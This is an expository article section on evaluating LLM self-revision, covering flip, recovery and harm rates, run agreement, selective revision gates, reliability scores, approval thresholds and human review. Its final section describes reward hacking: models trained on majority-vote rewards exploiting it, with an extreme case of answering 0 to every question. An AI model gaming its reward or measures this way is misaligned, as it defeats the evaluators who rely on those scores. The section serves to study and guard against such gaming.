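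Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied errors that had already survived one revision. On a trivia test, Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. Starting a new conversation corrected none of them, and asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The errors that were stable across rounds were also reproducible in new conversations, which is what a shared bias would produce. The revision prompt told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which probably made the answers look more stable than they would have with a neutral prompt.

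Tran's results are more encouraging in one respect. When the model had the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of the stable wrong answers and 62% of the stable right ones. Offering this option therefore revealed a difference between right and wrong answers that repeating the question had missed, although accepting the abstentions would have meant losing most of the stable right answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also found that combining agreement with another signal could improve error detection. On GSM8K, disagreement among 20 samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.783, and adding a perturbation-based score raised this to 0.821. Neither result shows that ordinary revision would help.

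Matching answers within one chain are weaker evidence than matching answers from separate runs, because each round starts from the previous answer. Debate between models shows a similar effect. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel's majority made 24 errors before any discussion, and the vote was split on 16 of them, which could have served as a warning. After three rounds of debate, it made 22 errors, all of them unanimous. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that, among answers that were unanimous after consultation, the votes from before it still helped to separate right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 on one medical test. Agreement should therefore be measured before the models see one another's answers.

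A model that readily approves its own work isn't necessarily a safer choice. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a list validated by physicians, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical test. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain this. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes (p = 0.66), so it doesn't help decide which answers to trust.

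Evidence about the newest models is limited. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 GSM8K problems, using a procedure that would replace an answer if fewer than half of three reworded prompts reproduced it. The procedure never replaced an answer. The test could not have shown a statistically significant benefit, because only four answers were wrong and significance requires at least six corrections, even if no correct answers are lost.

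Testing whether stability adds information beyond agreement has the same limit, because it requires enough unanimous wrong answers. If a model keeps 95% of its unanimous right answers and 85% of its unanimous wrong ones, an evaluator needs at least 50 of the wrong ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes a benchmark of about 625 questions if the model gives unanimous wrong answers to 8% of them, and about 2,500 if the rate is 2%.

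## Combining the measurements into a decision

An evaluation of revision usually informs a decision, such as whether to release a system, which of two models to use, or whether to keep the revision step. No single measurement is enough to make that decision, because each can be good even when the model revises poorly. For example, a model may have a low flip rate because it never corrects its mistakes.

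### Three systems with the same accuracy

Suppose three systems answer the same questions and revise every answer three times, and an evaluator runs the whole procedure five times. A question counts as confidently wrong for a system if all five of its runs end on the same wrong answer.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at rounds 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 60, 67, 72, 75% | 74, 74, 75, 75% | 75, 75, 75, 75% |
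| Recovery rate per round | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Harm rate per round | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Flip rate at round 3 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Run agreement at round 3 | 85% | 99% | 78% |
| Confidently wrong questions | 8% | 23% | 0% |

All three systems finish at 75%, but they need different treatment. System X's last revision still added three percentage points and changed one answer in seven, so stopping at round 3 is premature. If its revision rates stayed constant, its accuracy would approach 83%, but recovery rates usually fall as the easy errors run out, so the evaluator should measure a few more rounds before relying on that figure.

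System Y has settled, and nearly all of its remaining errors are the same in every run, so more revisions or more votes would leave it at about 75%. It has the best stability and agreement of the three, but that doesn't make its answers reliable. Ding found that GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong 48% of the time. To improve, System Y needs new information, such as a search result or the output of a program that checks the answer.

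System Z is accurate on average but gives different answers in different runs. That is bad for a customer who asks the same question twice, but it is the easiest fault to repair. If every run has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote over five runs is right 90% of the time.

Real results can be harder to classify. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on expert-level multiple-choice questions rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after a revision, but the gain was not significant. The revision changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A revision rate that high suggests the model is starting again each time, and the paper recommends treating it as a sign that the prompt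 or the task needs adjusting.

### What a spoiled answer costs

A change in accuracy weights a recovered answer and a spoiled one equally. This equal weighting can matter a lot when comparing two systems. Suppose system A starts at 80%, with a harm rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 8%, while system B starts at 70%, with a harm rate of 12% and a recovery rate of 42%.

| Per 100 questions, after one revision | System A | System B |
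|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recovered | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Change in right answers | +0.8 | +4.2 |
| Net value if a spoiled answer costs three times as much | −0.8 | −12.6 |
| Break-even cost ratio | 2 | 1.5 |

B's revision step gains five times as many points as A's. But if spoiling a right answer is weighted three times as heavily as recovering one, both systems lose by revising, and B loses far more. Revision is worthwhile only if the relative weight of a spoiled answer is less than the number of recovered answers divided by the number of spoiled ones, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B.

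The ratio of the harm from spoiling a correct answer to the benefit of correcting a wrong one needs a justification. If users see only the final answer, a wrong one does the same harm whether or not an earlier answer was right, so the ratio should be 1 and the change in accuracy is the right measure. A higher ratio makes sense if someone has already acted on the first answer and would have to undo the work, or if the spoiled answers tend to be on more important questions than the corrected ones.

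Zhang adds a price for computation:

value of revising = recovered − λ × spoiled − η × extra computation

Here λ is the cost ratio and η converts computation into the same units as right answers. Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0. Suppose the computation needed to revise 100 answers offsets the value of one more right answer. Then A's revision step isn't worth running even at λ = 1, but B's is.

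Deciding whether to revise is also separate from deciding which system to use. If the rates stayed constant, B's accuracy would never rise above 77.8% however often it revised, and A's first answers are already more accurate than that.

### Keep, revise or select

A developer can keep every first answer, revise every answer or revise selectively. Selective revision uses a rule, often called a gate, to determine which answers to revise. The gate can use anything available after the first answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words. If the software instead generates the revision and then picks one of the two answers, it may pick well, but it has already used the compute needed to generate the second answer.

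Chen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a gate. Let w be the share of wrong answers that the gate sends for revision and c the share of right ones:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × w × R − A × c × H

With a gate, R and H are the rates among the answers it selects. Suppose a gate for system B selects 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and revision works as well on these as on the rest. Revision then recovers 7.6 answers per 100 questions and spoils 1.7, so accuracy reaches 75.9%, compared with 74.2% if B revises everything. If a spoiled answer counts three times as much as a recovered one, revision produces a net gain of 2.5 per 100 questions with the gate, compared with a net loss of 12.6 without it.

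That gate is worth using at this cost ratio only if it selects wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones. The requirement is much stricter in a case that Chen and colleagues constructed, where the model starts at 74% accuracy, recovers 28% of the wrong answers it revises and spoils 96% of the right ones. In that case, the gate has to select wrong answers at almost ten times the rate of right ones, and even a fairly good confidence signal, with an AUROC of 0.80, could raise accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

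Signals from real models are often weaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of how models change their answers under peer pressure, reports a median AUROC of about 0.62 for predicting harmful changes from the model's initial confidence. Chen and colleagues looked for situations where a gate would help models of up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models changed many answers but gave poor signals about which changes to allow. Larger models gave better signals but changed too few answers for a gate to matter. Only one combination of model and task looked marginally promising, but its gain on held-out questions was negligible.

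Zhang's results are more varied. They include some clear successes and some expensive failures.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Always revised | Selectively revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, BoolQ | 87.7% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

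For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate let through 276 recoveries and 106 harmful changes, which produced a gain of 5.2 points instead of the 8.5-point loss without the gate. The Llama result shows why a gate should be compared with both the first answers and revising everything. Selective revision seems to add 26 points when compared with the first answers alone, but it gains only 0.6 points over revising everything.

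Selection missed a 27.6-point gain for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but the model may just have moved toward the more common answer. Giving that answer to every Corr2Cause question probably scores 84.8%, and the revision prompt included an instruction to correct any answer that the premise did not justify.

Zhang's gates beat both baselines in 19 of 25 BoolQ settings, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median improvement over the first answers was half a point or less on each benchmark. Simple rules based only on the length and format of the first output had median gains of 0.4 to 1.1 points. The comparison isn't controlled, because the rules covered different sets of models, but it suggests that some gates were mainly detecting unreadable answers. Ding found similarly little benefit from using agreement to route questions between models of different sizes. Sending every question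 to the mid-sized model worked better.

Zhang also warns that the gate results are exploratory. A gate learns from labelled questions and needs a threshold, so the evaluator must measure its success on questions used neither to train it nor to choose the threshold. Some of Zhang's older scripts searched for thresholds on the validation questions. The newer script reports any overlap between training and evaluation questions but doesn't reject it. Zhang could not trace every published result to the settings that produced it, so the 86.0% might be too high.

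The same caution applies to choosing among the three policies, since the highest of three scores is partly due to luck. Even when Zhang's procedure chose a policy for each setting, its choice did worse than the first answers in 10 of 82 settings. To keep themselves from peeking, Chen and colleagues encrypted the labels of half the questions until they had set the gate's threshold on the other half.

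### One score or several thresholds

Buyers and managers often want one number. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score for AI agents:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, routes and resource use across repeated runs. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Robustness is the average of three ratios, each of which is accuracy under one condition (tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions) divided by normal accuracy.

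They calculate a safety score but keep it out of the average because safety depends on rare events. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They treat safety as a condition the agent has to meet, whatever its other scores.

A similar objection applies to the three parts that they do average. An agent could fail the same quarter of its tasks in every run and always state 100% confidence. It would score 1 for consistency, 0.75 for predictability and, if rewording and faults made no difference, 1 for robustness, giving an overall reliability of 0.92. The formula has no term for accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately, so perfect agreement largely offsets the confident errors. They do advise users to examine the individual measures and change the weights where necessary.

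Systems X, Y and Z perform very differently, but averaging accuracy, run agreement and the share of questions without a confident wrong answer gives 84% for all three.

Multiplying scores is stricter, since one low value pulls the product down. *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose information changes as they work, multiplies a score for unbroken runs of success by a score for avoiding long runs of failure. An agent that alternates between success and failure gets a product of zero. But ClawArena then averages the product with the share of tasks completed, which is 50% for this agent, so its final score is 25%.

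Setting a threshold for each measurement prevents this kind of trade. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for approving high-risk systems, requires a system to pass on each of several dimensions, so high accuracy can't make up for weak human control. Suppose a developer requires at least 70% accuracy, at least 80% run agreement and confidently wrong answers on at most 10% of questions. System X passes, Y fails because of its repeated errors and Z fails because its runs disagree, so the developer also learns what to fix in Y and Z.

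Thresholds are partly arbitrary, and a system just below one is hardly different from a system just above it. Each extra threshold also gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 74% chance of passing them all. Evaluators should therefore set few thresholds, choose them before seeing the results, and test enough questions to keep the margin of error small.

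Only some measures should have a limit that a system must meet to be approved. Final accuracy and the share of confidently wrong answers are better candidates than the flip rate, because system X would fail a flip-rate limit for correcting its mistakes. Run agreement is also a candidate if users need the same answer every time. Recovery, harm and flip rates are more useful for explaining a result than for approving a system.

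### What the profile still needs

Even a full set of these measurements shows only how a system performs on the test questions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence from those conditions. The evidence also becomes outdated when the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects.

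The most important addition is accuracy on labelled cases that resemble real use. Suppose a system answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy, it scores 82%. If only 40% of users' questions are easy, users will get correct answers 66% of the time. The mix of questions also affects the value of revision, because the same rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones can raise accuracy when it starts low and reduce it when it starts high.

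Users also need to know which answers to doubt, and this depends partly on calibration. Among answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The system's confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Without it, a system could state 75% confidence for every answer and be right 75% of the time, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on their customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

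Repeating identical runs doesn't show what happens when a user phrases the question differently. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task's instructions in five ways and divided the accuracy on these versions by the original accuracy. Models generally handled simulated tool failures well, but many did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. A ratio of 1 can still hide changes, because ten newly wrong answers and ten newly right ones cancel out, so it is better to compare the versions question by question.

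Finally, errors differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, then calculate:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The safety score is an average, so it can hide the rare severe violations that were the reason for scoring safety separately. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks. A report should also list the number of violations at each level and describe the worst ones. On the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

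### When nobody checks the output

How good these results have to be depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. If a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a reviewer catches four out of five errors, only 2% of the final results are wrong. Without the reviewer, the system would need to be right 98% of the time to do as well. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

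| Who checks the output | What matters most |
|---|---|
| A person checks everything | A right answer among the attempts, and errors that are easy to spot |
| A person checks doubtful cases | Confidence that separates right from wrong answers, and few confidently wrong ones |
| Nobody | Success every time, limited damage from errors and a way to stop or undo actions |

The middle arrangement is riskier than it looks because, if the software flags a case when repeated runs disagree, it will let through unchecked every wrong answer that system Y repeats across runs.

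*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring autonomous agents by the probability that several attempts all succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure. With a 99% success rate the chance is 90%, and with a 99.9% success rate it is 99%.

Higher standards also take more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 representative cases without a single failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running 60 questions five times each does not count as 300 cases.

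An autonomous system can sometimes meet a high standard by attempting less. Pan and colleagues count recognizing incomplete reasoning and handing the case to a person as a success. They also recommend that independent software check each action before it takes effect, and that the system be unable to turn this check off.

### How developers can game the measures

Once a measure affects sales or approval, developers have a reason to improve the number instead of the system. Agreement is especially easy to raise. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, list majority voting among the signals that can replace an answer key in training. They also cite earlier work in which models trained for a long time on such signals exploited the reward and their performance collapsed. In the extreme case, a model rewarded for matching the majority of its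 own answers could earn the full reward by answering 0 to every question, with perfect run agreement and a flip rate of zero.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on competition problems using its own majority answers instead of the answer key. The majority's share of the answers grew much faster than in training with the real key, but without a matching improvement in accuracy.

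Training for stability can also damage a model's ability to learn from a correction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models to keep right answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a right answer, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one when given a note with supporting evidence. An evaluator who tested only resistance to pushback would have recorded a large improvement.

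The damage isn't inevitable, since the same training improved both abilities in Llama 3.1 8B on a trivia test. When Ma and colleagues trained the model on both goals at once, its resistance on the fact-checking test improved by 26.4 points and its use of evidence by 0.9 points. But joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The best defense is to publish measures in pairs, so that a shortcut that improves one will worsen the other.

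| Measure | Easy way to improve it | What reveals the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate or flip rate | Never change an answer | Recovery rate |
| Recovery rate | Change nearly every answer | Harm rate and a re-generation control |
| Run agreement | Always give the same answer | Accuracy |
| Share of confidently wrong answers | Add randomness | Run agreement and accuracy |
| Resistance to pushback | Ignore every objection | Corrections after sound evidence |
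| Calibration | State the average accuracy every time | Discrimination |

Pairing doesn't help if a developer trains on the test questions, because that can improve every measure at once. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the smallest share of a benchmark's datasets that a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model at the top of the ranking. The share depends on the rule that combines the datasets' scores, so organizers can choose a rule that makes rigging harder. They can also keep some questions private and replace them regularly.
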